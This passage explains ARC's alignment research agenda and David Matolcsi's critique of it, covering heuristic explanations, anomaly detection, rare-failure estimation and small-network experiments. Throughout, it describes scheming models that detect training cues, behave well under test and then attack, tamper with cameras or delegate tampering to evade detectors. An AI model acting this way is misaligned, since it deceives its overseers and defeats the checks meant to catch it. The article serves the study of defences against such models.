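# David Matolcsi's "Obstacles in ARC's agenda" (2025): a researcher's public critique of his own former work

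## ARC's plan: explain a network's behaviour, then use the explanation to catch failures

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a research group in Berkeley, California, working on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. David Matolcsi worked there as a theorist from October 2023 to January 2025. In spring 2025 he published three posts on the forum LessWrong explaining the group's research plan and his reasons for doubting it. The first is about finding explanations of what a neural network does. The other two, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* and *Low Probability Estimation*, are about using those explanations. ARC recommended the series in a short blog notice, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, to readers who wanted to understand the plan and the objections to it. The posts do not cover the work of ARC's former model evaluation team,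 which is now the separate organisation METR.

Matolcsi wrote about the plan as it stood in early 2025. ARC has since rebuilt much of it around a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, as the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes.

### Why good test results are not enough

Developers mostly judge an AI model by running it on many inputs and checking the outputs. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, a Harvard thesis written largely during a research visit to ARC, describes how this could fail. If training left a model with a goal its developers did not intend, the model could check each input for signs of whether it is still in training, such as the dates on newspaper headlines. It would act exactly like a well-behaved model whenever the input might plausibly come from training, and pursue its own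 goal otherwise. This is called scheming, or deceptive alignment. If the model reads the signs well enough, testing before deployment cannot distinguish it from an honest model.

The standard example from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a diamond in a vault. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a machine learning system predicts what a set of cameras will show over the next hour. Sometimes it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, and sometimes because somebody will tamper with the cameras or swap the diamond for a fake. Anyone grading only the predicted pictures would give both cases the same mark, even though the computations differ because the system is modelling different events. ARC calls the general problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what its internal workings represent as true, rather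 than what a person watching the cameras would conclude.

So ARC wants to examine the reason for an output as well as the output. It wants what it calls a mechanistic explanation, which derives the output from only the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its inputs. Suppose someone explains that the system predicts a diamond because its developers trained it to match reality, and real diamonds tend to stay where they are. That explanation isn't mechanistic, because it relies on how the model came about.

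### Explanations that fall short of proof

The strictest mechanistic explanation would be a proof, but ARC does not expect anyone to prove that a complex predictor's weights make a predicted diamond stay in place from one moment to the next. It looks instead for a heuristic explanation (or heuristic argument), which is a formal account of why a computation behaves as it does, without a guarantee that the account is right.

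Mathematicians already reason this way, informally. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses the example of the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. Mathematicians had no proof of it when Matolcsi wrote, but they generally found a short argument for it convincing. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. The chance that x and x + 2 are both prime is extremely hard to calculate, so the argument presumes that the two events are independent and multiplies their probabilities to get 1/ln²N. That predicts about N/ln²N twin prime pairs up to N, a number that grows without limit as N grows, so there should be infinitely many pairs.

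Every step is an ordinary deduction except the presumption of independence, which new information can overturn. The same argument would imply that there are infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is also prime, which is false because one of the two numbers is always even. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30 per cent. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime, but divisibility by larger primes partly offsets this. Without a proof, nobody can rule out another correlation that would change the answer completely.

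The argument also differs from an experiment. Counting twin primes up to some large number and extrapolating would not explain why the pattern should continue.

Christiano and colleagues wanted to turn this habit into an algorithm. A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and returns no verdict on the statement if the proof fails. Their proposed counterpart, a heuristic estimator, takes a statement and any number of arguments, and always returns a best guess. A new argument about an overlooked correlation changes the guess. They listed six properties that a sensible estimator should have, but knew of no estimator with all six. One is that the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, as with expected values. Another is that an irrelevant argument shouldn't change the estimate.

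Wu gives a simple example of this kind of reasoning for neural networks, called covariance propagation. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Covariance propagation follows the whole distribution of inputs through the layers at once. It treats the values at each layer as a bell curve in many dimensions and tracks only the mean μ and covariance Σ. A linear step with weights A and constants b changes the mean to exactly Aμ + b and the covariance to exactly AΣAᵀ. After a ReLU, the values no longer follow a bell curve, but the method keeps only their mean and covariance and proceeds as if they did.

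The advantage over sampling is clearest for rare events. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x − 10), with x drawn from a standard bell curve. Its output exceeds zero about once in 10²³ inputs, so any sample of practical size contains only zeros, and sampling cannot distinguish this network from one that always outputs zero. The calculation uses no samples and gives a tiny positive average. ARC used methods like this as simple stand-ins for the far richer explanations it hoped to find.

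### The no-coincidence principle

ARC expects a large trained network to have such an explanation because of a conjecture about mathematics in general. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason behind them. If the digit 3 turned out to make up 11 per cent of the digits of π, where 10 per cent is expected, there should be an understandable explanation for the excess, even if it fell short of a proof. ARC's no-coincidence principle is that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation that, in the right formal language, is not much longer than the statement of the fact. A neural network is a mathematical object, and a trained one predicts its training data far better than one with random weights. If the principle holds, that surprising fact has an explanation of manageable size.

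In this form the principle is too vague to test. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives an exact version for reversible circuits. Each circuit turns a string of 3n bits into a string of the same length, and different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit has the surprising property if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

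This property is very unlikely to arise by chance. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs as a random permutation would, each of these has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none does is therefore about (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ), or roughly e^(−2ⁿ). With n = 10, there are about a million such inputs, and about a thousand of them would be expected to give such an output. The chance that none does is e^(−1024), a number with more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. A circuit that has the property therefore almost certainly has some special structure that produces it.

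The conjecture asserts that a fast program, the verifier, can recognise such structure once somebody points it out. The verifier receives the circuit and a second string of bits, called the advice, and it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. It has to meet two conditions:

- For every circuit with the surprising property, some advice string of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
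- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes it accept.

The advice serves as the explanation. For a circuit that flips every bit, the advice only needs to contain that fact, because an input ending in n zeros must then give an output ending in n ones.

The conjecture depends on allowing the verifier some mistakes. Some circuits leave their first n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n without any visible pattern. By the same sort of calculation as before, such a circuit has the surprising property with probability of about 1/e, or 37 per cent, and its structure gives no hint whether it does. The verifier must accept every circuit that has the property, so it will also accept some of this kind that lack it. If the second condition required 100 per cent instead of 99, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

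In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), researchers outside ARC, treat the conjecture as a measure of how far AI systems can be interpreted. A working verifier would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. If the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and people should expect to find them inside AI models. Dunbar and Aaronson also moved the question closer to real systems by replacing the reversible circuits with very wide, randomly weighted neural networks. Such networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs, as the argument requires, exactly when their nonlinear function averages zero over inputs drawn from a bell curve. The plain ReLU doesn't meet this condition unless it is shifted down by a constant.

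ARC said that if the conjecture were refuted, it might stop believing that neural networks are explainable and might change its research direction. Even if the conjecture is true, ARC would still need a method for finding short explanations, because the conjecture asserts only that they exist.

### Finding the explanation while the model trains

According to Matolcsi's first post, ARC intended to find explanations in a similar way to how developers train networks. Developers choose a loss function, a formula that scores the network's errors, and use gradient descent to lower the score by adjusting the weights in many small steps. ARC wanted a second loss function that would score explanations by how well they account for the model's behaviour. A similar search could then improve the explanation step by step while the model trained.

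The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that the search for an explanation might be feasible. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters (another word for weights). If an explanation of some behaviour of GPT-3 also needs at most 175 billion parameters, a blind search would take no longer to find the explanation than to find the model. In a gradual search, the same reasoning would have to hold at each step, so that when a small change improves the model, a change of no greater size is enough to update the explanation. Running the two searches together helps because the explanation never has to be built from scratch for a finished model.

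ARC acknowledged that explanations are not always smaller than what they explain. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, the rules fit into perhaps 200 bits, but explaining a correlation between two distant cells may involve a moving pattern that takes more bits to describe. Such a pattern produces a noticeable correlation only if it arises often by chance, so a search that uses as much computing power as the simulation will find it just as soon. ARC called it plausible that, in general, finding an explanation takes no more computing power than finding and running the model, but it had neither a strong argument for this claim nor a clear counterexample.

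A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next piece of a text. At that stage, the search would find an explanation of why the model predicts text so well. Later training adapts the model to particular tasks. The explanation would have to be general enough for the search to adapt it too, for example to explain why the model's actions keep a diamond visible on camera.

The search would have a fixed budget, set as a percentage of the computing power used to train the model. This is the extra computing power developers would use for safety, and ARC hoped to keep it small. Because no such budget is enough to explain everything about a large model, the loss function has to reflect how much each fact matters, so that the search reaches whatever could conceal deception before the budget runs out. ARC calls this capacity allocation.

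People would not read the explanation, because with billions of parameters it would be too large for anyone to understand. ARC also did not think it safe to assume that the dangerous parts of a model's workings will make sense to humans. The plan differs here from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the insides of trained networks to describe how they work in human terms.

### Two uses for the explanation

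An explanation that nobody reads is useful only if an algorithm can do something with it. ARC had two tasks in mind.

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) flags an output that looks normal but came about for a different reason than usual. In the vault example, the developers first collect a large and varied set of cases in which they are sure nobody touched the cameras. In all of these, the cameras show the diamond because it is there, so an explanation of the images has to involve the real diamond. The images stay the same because light keeps bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms. When the model is in use, the algorithm compares its internal activity on each new input with this explanation. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a perfect copy between two video frames, the image is unchanged, but the explanation no longer applies because the atoms are different, and the algorithm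 raises an alarm.

MAD looks for unusual processing, which can occur even on an input that seems innocent, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. For this reason, Alignment Research Center researchers hoped MAD would also work against scheming. Their example is a model trained to predict videos whose goal is to create as many paperclips as possible. During training it predicts honestly because that keeps it in service, and its answers depend on how it represents the scene. Once deployed, it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion, and its answers depend on its strategy instead. If MAD can distinguish these two mechanisms, the operators can shut the system down and retrain it on the input that set off the alarm.

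Low probability estimation (LPE) means estimating the chance of a behaviour too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) defined the behaviour by assuming a catastrophe detector, a program that reliably judges whether an action the model proposes would be catastrophic but is too slow to check every action. A detector as fast as the model would make the rest of the plan unnecessary, since developers could block whatever it flagged. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which reports joint work involving Matolcsi, suggests how developers might build the slow kind. A weaker model that they trust would get much more time than the stronger model. It could question the stronger model about each part of a proposed action, run its own experiments, and flag anything it failed to understand. ARC treated the detector mainly as a temporary assumption and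 hoped to do without it later.

The detector makes it possible to define the risk precisely, as the probability that the model, given a random input from some specified range, proposes an action that the detector classifies as catastrophic. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi supposes there is enough computing power to run the model and the detector 10,000 times. A model that causes a catastrophe on one input in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of causing none in those runs. A model with a risk of one in a trillion will almost certainly cause none either. A clean record therefore cannot distinguish the two models, although over a billion uses the first would cause around 10,000 catastrophes and the second almost certainly none.

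An explanation could provide the missing probability by multiplication, as in the twin prime argument. ARC's example is a detector that flags an action only when 20 measurements are all too large. Suppose the explanation traces each measurement to a feature inside the model that is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. This calculation doesn't require finding an input that causes a catastrophe.

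The estimate would not have to be precise to expose a scheming model. ARC expected such a model to have a far higher true rate of catastrophe than an honest one, even if both had passed every test. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so an honest model is very unlikely to take one by accident, while a scheming model takes them on purpose and will occasionally misjudge whether it is still in training.

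Developers could also use the estimate in training. At present, red teams, which try to provoke a model into misbehaving, have to find an actual input that does it. With LPE, they could instead describe a whole range of inputs on which the estimated risk is high, and training could lower that risk before anyone had seen a failure.

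## Can adequate explanations be found?

Both uses require an explanation, and Matolcsi's first post is about how hard it would be to get one. Replies came in two rounds, first in comments under the post in 2025 and then in 2026, after ARC had changed its plan.

### Facts that seem to have no short explanation

Matolcsi doubted the no-coincidence principle, though he thought it might be true. He and his colleagues went through many famous theorems and conjectures, and for almost all of them they found a heuristic argument that seemed about as simple as the statement. He was less convinced by their arguments for the Basel problem (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6) and for Jacobi's four-square theorem, which gives the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum of four squares. Such cases are hard to judge because nobody has a formal language for these arguments or a definition of their simplicity.

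The Hadamard conjecture worried Matolcsi more. It is the claim that whenever n is a multiple of four, an n-by-n grid can be filled with +1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it.

The method that works for twin primes gives the wrong answer here. In a random 20-by-20 grid, two given rows agree in exactly half of their positions with a probability of about 17.6 per cent. If the 190 pairs of rows were independent, the expected number of grids in which every pair does so, out of 2⁴⁰⁰ possible grids, would be about 10⁻²³. Yet such grids exist, so the independence assumption must leave out some structure. Matolcsi wrote that ARC was more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation nobody has found, which he called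 an awkward foundation for an alignment plan.

Jacob Hilton, an ARC researcher, defended the principle in other LessWrong discussions in early 2025. He stressed that it allows for coincidences. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, about ten should occur by chance, and only a pattern too unlikely to arise this way needs an explanation. ARC had also tested a version of the principle on graphs with surprisingly many triangles. It held there, but Hilton thought the reason was relatively uninteresting because the setting was too simple. Neither point provides the missing argument for the Hadamard conjecture.

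Even if every surprising fact has an explanation, finding it might take too much computation. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the group in 2026, says good explanations very likely exist, but he considers it much less certain that they can be found efficiently enough. Most of Matolcsi's objections concern this search.

### Patterns with no explanation inside the model

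Matolcsi worried most about what he called empirical regularities, patterns that a model learned from data and that nothing inside the model explains. For example, the language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama". A full explanation would involve the 2008 election, the economic conditions behind it, and eventually all of history, none of which is in GPT-2's weights. For anyone explaining the model, it is simply a fact about the training data that "Obama" usually follows "Barack".

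Once ARC accepts that some facts need no further explanation, it has to keep the search for explanations from treating dangerous facts the same way. Suppose a model behaves nicely whenever a test prompt asks it to. The search could record this as a pattern in the training data and stop there. That explanation would fit an honest model and a scheming one equally well. Matolcsi noticed that ARC often postponed its hardest questions until it had solved the problem of empirical regularities, and he came to think the project would probably fail at that problem.

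ARC was avoiding the problem for the time being by studying small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Both the network and the task are fully defined, so in principle everything has an explanation. In a comment, an ARC researcher argued that a formal framework for heuristic arguments would be valuable in itself if people could convincingly apply it to neural networks. The researcher added that MAD and LPE were mainly test cases for such a framework. Matolcsi replied that the framework would still have to handle empirical regularities to work on arbitrary networks, and he asked for an example of a useful goal that would avoid them.

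After discussing this with others, the researcher conceded that no realistic use in alignment could avoid empirical regularities, because any model capable enough to be a concern will have learned from real data. The one possible exception was LPE with a mathematically defined input range and catastrophe. He did not find this compelling, partly because the restriction would limit LPE's value and partly because explaining even a formally defined event might involve empirical regularities. He still thought it easier to develop heuristic explanations first, since the problem of empirical regularities would then become more concrete, but he now saw a case for working on both in parallel.

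Another exchange was about defining the inputs formally by having a second network generate them from random numbers. The chance that the model triggers a catastrophe detector would then be a purely mathematical quantity. But developers would have to train the generator on real data, so explaining its behaviour would raise the same problem.

### Spending a limited budget on the right facts

In 2025, ARC relied on capacity allocation to direct the search for explanations to the facts that matter most, and did not plan to draw a sharp line around which facts need explaining. Matolcsi uses an example about an apple and the Moon to show how this approach could fail.

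Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. It uses both facts when it makes decisions, but it has no theory that connects them. An explanation of its behaviour has to include both. By most standards, the explanation would be better if it derived both from gravity, so a loss function that rewards deeper explanations would push the search towards rediscovering Newton's theory. ARC expected the search to be feasible because explaining something should take no more computing power than learning it. That reasoning doesn't apply here, because the model never learned the theory. The search could use far more computing power than training did, and run out before it reached the facts about deception.

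Rewarding only shallow explanations would cause the opposite problem. If a model behaves nicely because it wants power and expects good behaviour in testing to help it get power, the search has to break "it behaves nicely" down into those two facts. It must therefore keep going in this case but stop early in the case of the apple and the Moon. Matolcsi wasn't sure that the obvious way to distinguish the cases, explaining only what the model itself understands, makes sense. It may treat the model too much like a person, and it means nothing for a tiny network that finds the second-largest number in a list.

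He also did not think that explanations could cover only the model's thinking and leave out its picture of the world. The two are probably hard to separate, and some facts about the world matter for safety. For example, an estimate of how likely a model is to see the signal for a coup depends on the model's picture of what it will encounter once deployed. A model's thinking may also contain many puzzles unrelated to deception, as human psychology does.

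ARC's other idea was to work backwards from a catastrophe detector. Researchers would join the model and the detector into one large network and explain why it so rarely outputs "catastrophic". The search for an explanation could then trace that output back to the parts of the model that affect it and ignore the rest. Matolcsi agreed that this might help in theory, but ARC had no method for tracing the output back.

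One commenter argued that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. A language model memorises the name "Barack Obama" but learns a general rule for falling fruit. Gradient descent finds this balance by reducing the model's errors, without anyone specifying it. A loss function for explanations would only need to copy that balance, treating a fact as basic only where training does. On this argument, the search for explanations would not treat deception as basic, because a model deceives deliberately, for reasons represented inside it.

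Matolcsi was not persuaded. He wasn't very surprised that training finds a productive balance, because training favours simple models that fit the data, but this doesn't rule out scheming. The search for explanations would have to explain scheming reliably, even though he thought scheming neither improves the model's performance nor makes anything simpler, while leaving out all the other facts that are irrelevant to performance. He could not see why the search would include one and leave out the rest. The commenter's argument works only if the search has to explain why the model behaves well in training, because if recording the good behaviour as a fact is enough, the search can leave out the scheming.

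### ARC's 2026 answer: explain the whole computation

A researcher who had returned to ARC replied to the post in 2026 with a different plan. In 2025, ARC had expected to treat even some logical facts as empirical regularities, such as the chess players' rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. The researcher agreed that this had been alarming, since a search that accepts the queen's value without explanation might accept the model's honesty in the same way. ARC now intends to explain everything about a purely computational system. For a chess program and a given opponent, it should be possible to calculate how much less often the program wins after losing its queen more accurately than by playing a batch of games. Empirical regularities are needed only when the inputs come from an unknown source, such as people typing questions.

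The new plan also changes what the explanation contains. ARC previously imagined a single heuristic estimator, G(X|π), where X is the quantity to estimate and π is the argument. It now imagines a family of estimators, G_m(X|π), where m is the available computing power. π describes any structure in X. If X is random, π can be empty and the estimate should still be good. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single π, also of about a trillion parameters, that helps answer all typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice.

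The search therefore records in π the structure that training builds into the network, with no need to select which behaviours to explain. π leaves out the countless details that have no pattern behind them, and the estimator computes more of these as m increases. In Matolcsi's example, π would not include a theory of gravity that the model never learned.

The standard for a good estimate comes from the matching sampling principle, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduced in 2025. The principle is a conjecture that, for any computing budget, some mechanistic estimator with suitable advice has an average squared error no higher than that of random sampling. An average-case version applies to random instances of any given type of network, and there the estimator should need no advice.

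Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a problem about primes to illustrate how mechanistic estimation differs from sampling. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds 600 scores of +1 and 400 of −1, for a total of 200. Sampling divides this total by 1,000 and estimates 0.2, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. A mechanistic estimator can instead start from the presumption that both scores are equally likely and that different numbers are independent. The checked numbers are then no evidence about the others, so it divides 200 by 2³⁰ and estimates about 0.0000002. If the presumption is wrong, ARC expects there to be an argument that would correct the estimate when given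 to the estimator as advice.

ARC expects mechanistic estimators to help against scheming because they never rely on the assumption that untested cases are like tested ones, for the whole model or any part of it.

ARC has estimators that beat sampling for wide networks with random weights. These estimators start from the same bell-curve approximation as covariance propagation and then correct for the simplest departures from it, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. Training can make much more complicated departures important. The advice would have to identify them, and ARC does not yet know how to produce such advice. Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

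ARC also thinks it has to collect the advice while the network trains. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this well, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. ARC might avoid this problem by watching training and recording each piece of structure as it appears. But as Matolcsi had already pointed out, a company might keep building on an old base model whose training ARC never observed. He believed that ARC accepted this could make the plan fail, and that it might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

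### Facts about the world outside the model

The 2026 plan still relies on facts about real data, so ARC has to answer Matolcsi's question about the model that behaves nicely. ARC proposes looking for the simplest facts about the data that, together with the weights, imply the model's performance. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up very few of a model's parameters, but "this model behaves nicely on these inputs" is about as complicated as the model itself. It could be a fact about the data if somebody had discarded every input on which the model misbehaved, but no reasonable learning method would adopt that hypothesis.

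This is a better answer than the 2025 comparison with training. The model's good behaviour now counts as a result of its computation, so the explanation has to derive it. ARC still has to do some capacity allocation, because it must decide which facts about the data to learn. It hopes that learning everything needed to predict the model's loss will cover whatever the model could have learned from the data.

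Learning about the data means relying on samples, which ARC refuses to do when studying the model. Winer defends the difference by arguing that training has shaped the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has shaped the outside world this way except deliberately poisoned data. In his simplest example, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread but an unknown average. Researchers estimate the average from samples, then calculate the model's expected output over the whole curve. The error shrinks at the same rate as if they ran every sample through the model, but is smaller by a constant factor.

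Real text is much more complicated than a bell curve. Winer acknowledged that ARC had spent "very little time" thinking concretely about real data, though he believed the problem had recently turned into a series of well-defined technical questions. The researcher who replied to Matolcsi was fairly confident that ARC could solve it, and thought it reasonable for ARC to see first whether it could explain purely computational systems. So far, the answer on empirical regularities is an argument that ARC has not tested on a realistic model.

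Matolcsi had a related worry about models that use tools such as a Python interpreter or a search engine, because their success depends partly on things outside their weights. In 2025, ARC held that the explanation should contain as much information about these things as the model does. Matolcsi never understood how this fitted with ARC's aim of explaining why the model actually succeeds, not just why it predicts that it will. The 2026 reply treats a fact such as "the calculator returns correct answers" as something to learn about the environment, in the same flexible form that machine learning uses for other facts. This makes clear that the aim is to explain the model's actual success, though the method would still have to account for everything on the internet.

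Outcomes that depend on other agents are harder to explain. People expect to find food in a shop because its employees are competent and their job is to stock the shelves, though few people could describe the whole supply chain. Matolcsi called this a teleological explanation, one that relies on somebody's goals. He expected explanations of an AI's actions to need such steps. But if the explanation is only that a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, it applies equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

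The same problem arises if the AI delegates the work to people or to another AI. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, Matolcsi recalls outsiders asking what would happen if the AI built a robot to tamper with the cameras. He would answer that ARC wanted explanations that carry over through delegated actions, but he had no answer when they asked what that meant.

In the 2026 reply, the researcher accepts that if an AI builds another AI, both the developers and the first AI will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned. ARC hopes to give AI researchers the same alignment techniques it gives human researchers, but does not promise to align every future system. That narrows the plan's aim, but it doesn't settle how much of an explanation may rest on an agent's goals. Matolcsi thanked the researcher for the update and said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond constructively.

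### A test on very small networks

Matolcsi wrote that he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" if ARC found one method that could explain several small networks performing different algorithmic tasks, and that he would then have some hope that the method could extend to real data. A method that explained networks for only one task would also impress him, but he would want to see how it worked before becoming much more optimistic.

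In January 2026, ARC released a collection of such networks, ranging from 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes the attempts to explain them, including work by Matolcsi himself. The collection covers four kinds of task. ARC had spent by far the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list, and it discusses three of them:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
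|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial |

ARC counts a network as explained when it has a good mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. For the 10-parameter network, the researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions, and the network applies a single linear formula in each. The formula is always right in four of the regions, and in the other two it is wrong only when the two numbers are almost equal. From this they calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Reaching the same precision by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

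They also used a method ARC calls surprise accounting to measure how much luck the explanation left unexplained. Each check with an unlikely result adds to a total measured in bits, where one bit is as surprising as correctly guessing a coin toss. The total was about 40 bits. For a full understanding, the total should be no greater than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, and ARC thought 40 bits plausibly met that standard.

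Checking every region separately would not work for much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the work, and their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling.

The 432-parameter network was too deep for this. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number up to the previous step, and others compute the largest number with one item left out. The researchers used the idea to build by hand a network that was 99 per cent accurate. But most of the other neurons have denser connections, and the researchers could not match them to the hand-built version. They also could not account for the errors in their approximations, so they could not produce an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy.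 ARC set this as a public challenge and said matching sampling on most of the larger networks would be a major research breakthrough.

These results do not meet Matolcsi's test. The two successful explanations were for the same task, and researchers found them largely by hand, whereas ARC's plan requires an automatic search.

Progress since then has been limited. Two LessWrong readers described how parts of the 432-parameter network work, but neither gave the accuracy estimate ARC wanted. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC* in August 2026, ARC's side acknowledged that it could not yet succeed "even for the simplest networks", presumably meaning that it could not do so with a general method. Explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a major milestone.

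A commenter there reported calculating the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights and getting 0.953019, which exactly matched a sampled figure. The code was private, so other readers could not check the calculation. The exact match is a reason for caution, because a sampled figure contains random error and an independent calculation would normally differ from it slightly. A calculation that used the same samples would match it exactly. ARC's blog had announced no solution to the challenge by mid-November 2026.

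## Can explanations detect anomalies and estimate rare failures?

In his second and third posts, Matolcsi asks whether MAD and LPE would work if ARC found a good explanation of a model. He raised separate objections to each, but he was more worried that nobody at ARC knew what the algorithms would look like.

### Checking a fast model against a slow one

It is often unclear what should count as an anomaly, so ARC usually started with an easier problem called safe distillation. Developers have a trusted model that works slowly, through long chains of reasoning. They train a second model to give the same answers much faster. The second model is smarter and might be a schemer. An anomaly here is any case where its answer differs from what the trusted model would have given. The task is to catch these cases in about the time the fast model takes to answer, which rules out running the trusted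 model.

Matolcsi accepted that this could work in principle. The fast model learned to solve the same problems, so some part of it should predict the trusted model's answer even when the fast model gives a different one. But he couldn't see how the trusted model would help anyone find that part. ARC's rough idea was to look for parts of the two models that play the same role.

Matolcsi uses chess to illustrate why this looks hopeless. In his example, the trusted model is minimax, which searches every possible continuation of the game and would take an astronomically long time. The fast model is a strong chess-playing neural network. The two often choose the same move, and a MAD algorithm would have to explain why in order to notice when the network plays badly on purpose. Matolcsi could not imagine matching the network's activations to parts of an exhaustive search.

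He thought more realistic cases were similarly hopeless, such as matching a model that answers in a single pass through its layers to one that reasons at length. If the models can also search the web or consult people, their agreement depends partly on what they learn that way, so empirical regularities matter again.

A slow catastrophe detector has the same weakness, since a trusted model is a detector for tasks with only one safe answer. Most of ARC's theoretical work while Matolcsi worked there assumed such a detector. If it helps as little as he thought, ARC would have to solve the general problem anyway.

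### Harmless events that look new

In the general problem, developers have only examples in which they are sure the AI protected the diamond honestly. Suppose none of them involves nanobots. After deployment, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place. The cameras show a diamond because it is still there, but much of the explanation for the image is absent from the examples. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any rule would accept this case and still flag a tampered camera.

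Matolcsi's colleagues agreed that a method based only on examples would raise some false alarms. He thought they would be constant, and that even a robber using a slightly unfamiliar drill would set one off, while others thought only something more outlandish would. Without an algorithm to examine, he wasn't sure the disagreement meant much. In a comment under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher listed false alarms among the objections that worried him most, though he added that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could overcome them.

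ARC's proposed fix relies on the fact that half-finished tampering can leave two cameras showing different things. The researchers would need a system that predicts what the cameras will show if the AI carries out a given plan. They would remove some actions from the plan and look at the new prediction.

If an AI protects the diamond by locking the vault, removing that action lets the robber steal the diamond, but the cameras still agree because both show an empty vault. Suppose instead that the AI steals the diamond and feeds a false picture to each camera. If the researchers remove only the action that deals with the second camera, the first still shows a diamond while the second shows an empty vault, and this mismatch reveals the tampering. The nanobot defence would pass this test, because removing part of it might lose the diamond but would not make the cameras differ.

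Matolcsi thought the idea was clever, but an AI could avoid the test by delegating the tampering. If it hires somebody to tamper with both cameras, both show a false picture unless the researchers remove the hiring from its plan, in which case neither does. The researchers could not get a false picture on only one camera by removing the AI's own actions.

ARC's answer was to remove parts of the explanation, such as the fact that the hired person will tamper with the first camera. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An explanation of why an honest AI succeeds also includes facts such as that gravity is constant, and he had no idea whether removing that fact would make the predicted pictures differ. The explanation would have to include the hired person's goals too, which raises the problem of teleological explanations again.

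The test could also flag an honest AI. Suppose a robber wants to steal the diamond and make both cameras show it still in place, and the AI protects the diamond and both cameras. If the researchers remove the actions that protect the diamond and the second camera, the robber gets the diamond. The first camera, still protected, shows an empty vault, while the second shows the robber's false picture, so the cameras differ even though the AI did nothing wrong. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote.

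Matolcsi was less worried about the number of partial plans. A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion, but he thought an efficient search could probably handle them. His more basic doubt was whether the test needed heuristic explanations at all, since researchers can already delete parts of a model's input, or add noise to its activations, and look for signs of deception. He supported such experiments, but the two-camera test seemed to him like an idea ARC had added after its original proposal failed on unfamiliar situations. He acknowledged that he might have misunderstood it.

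### A schemer's usual reason

ARC also wanted MAD to catch schemers. Matolcsi pointed out that a schemer may have the same reason for behaving well in training as for attacking its operators later. It always does whatever most helps it gain power. During training that means being helpful, and at some point after deployment it means attacking.

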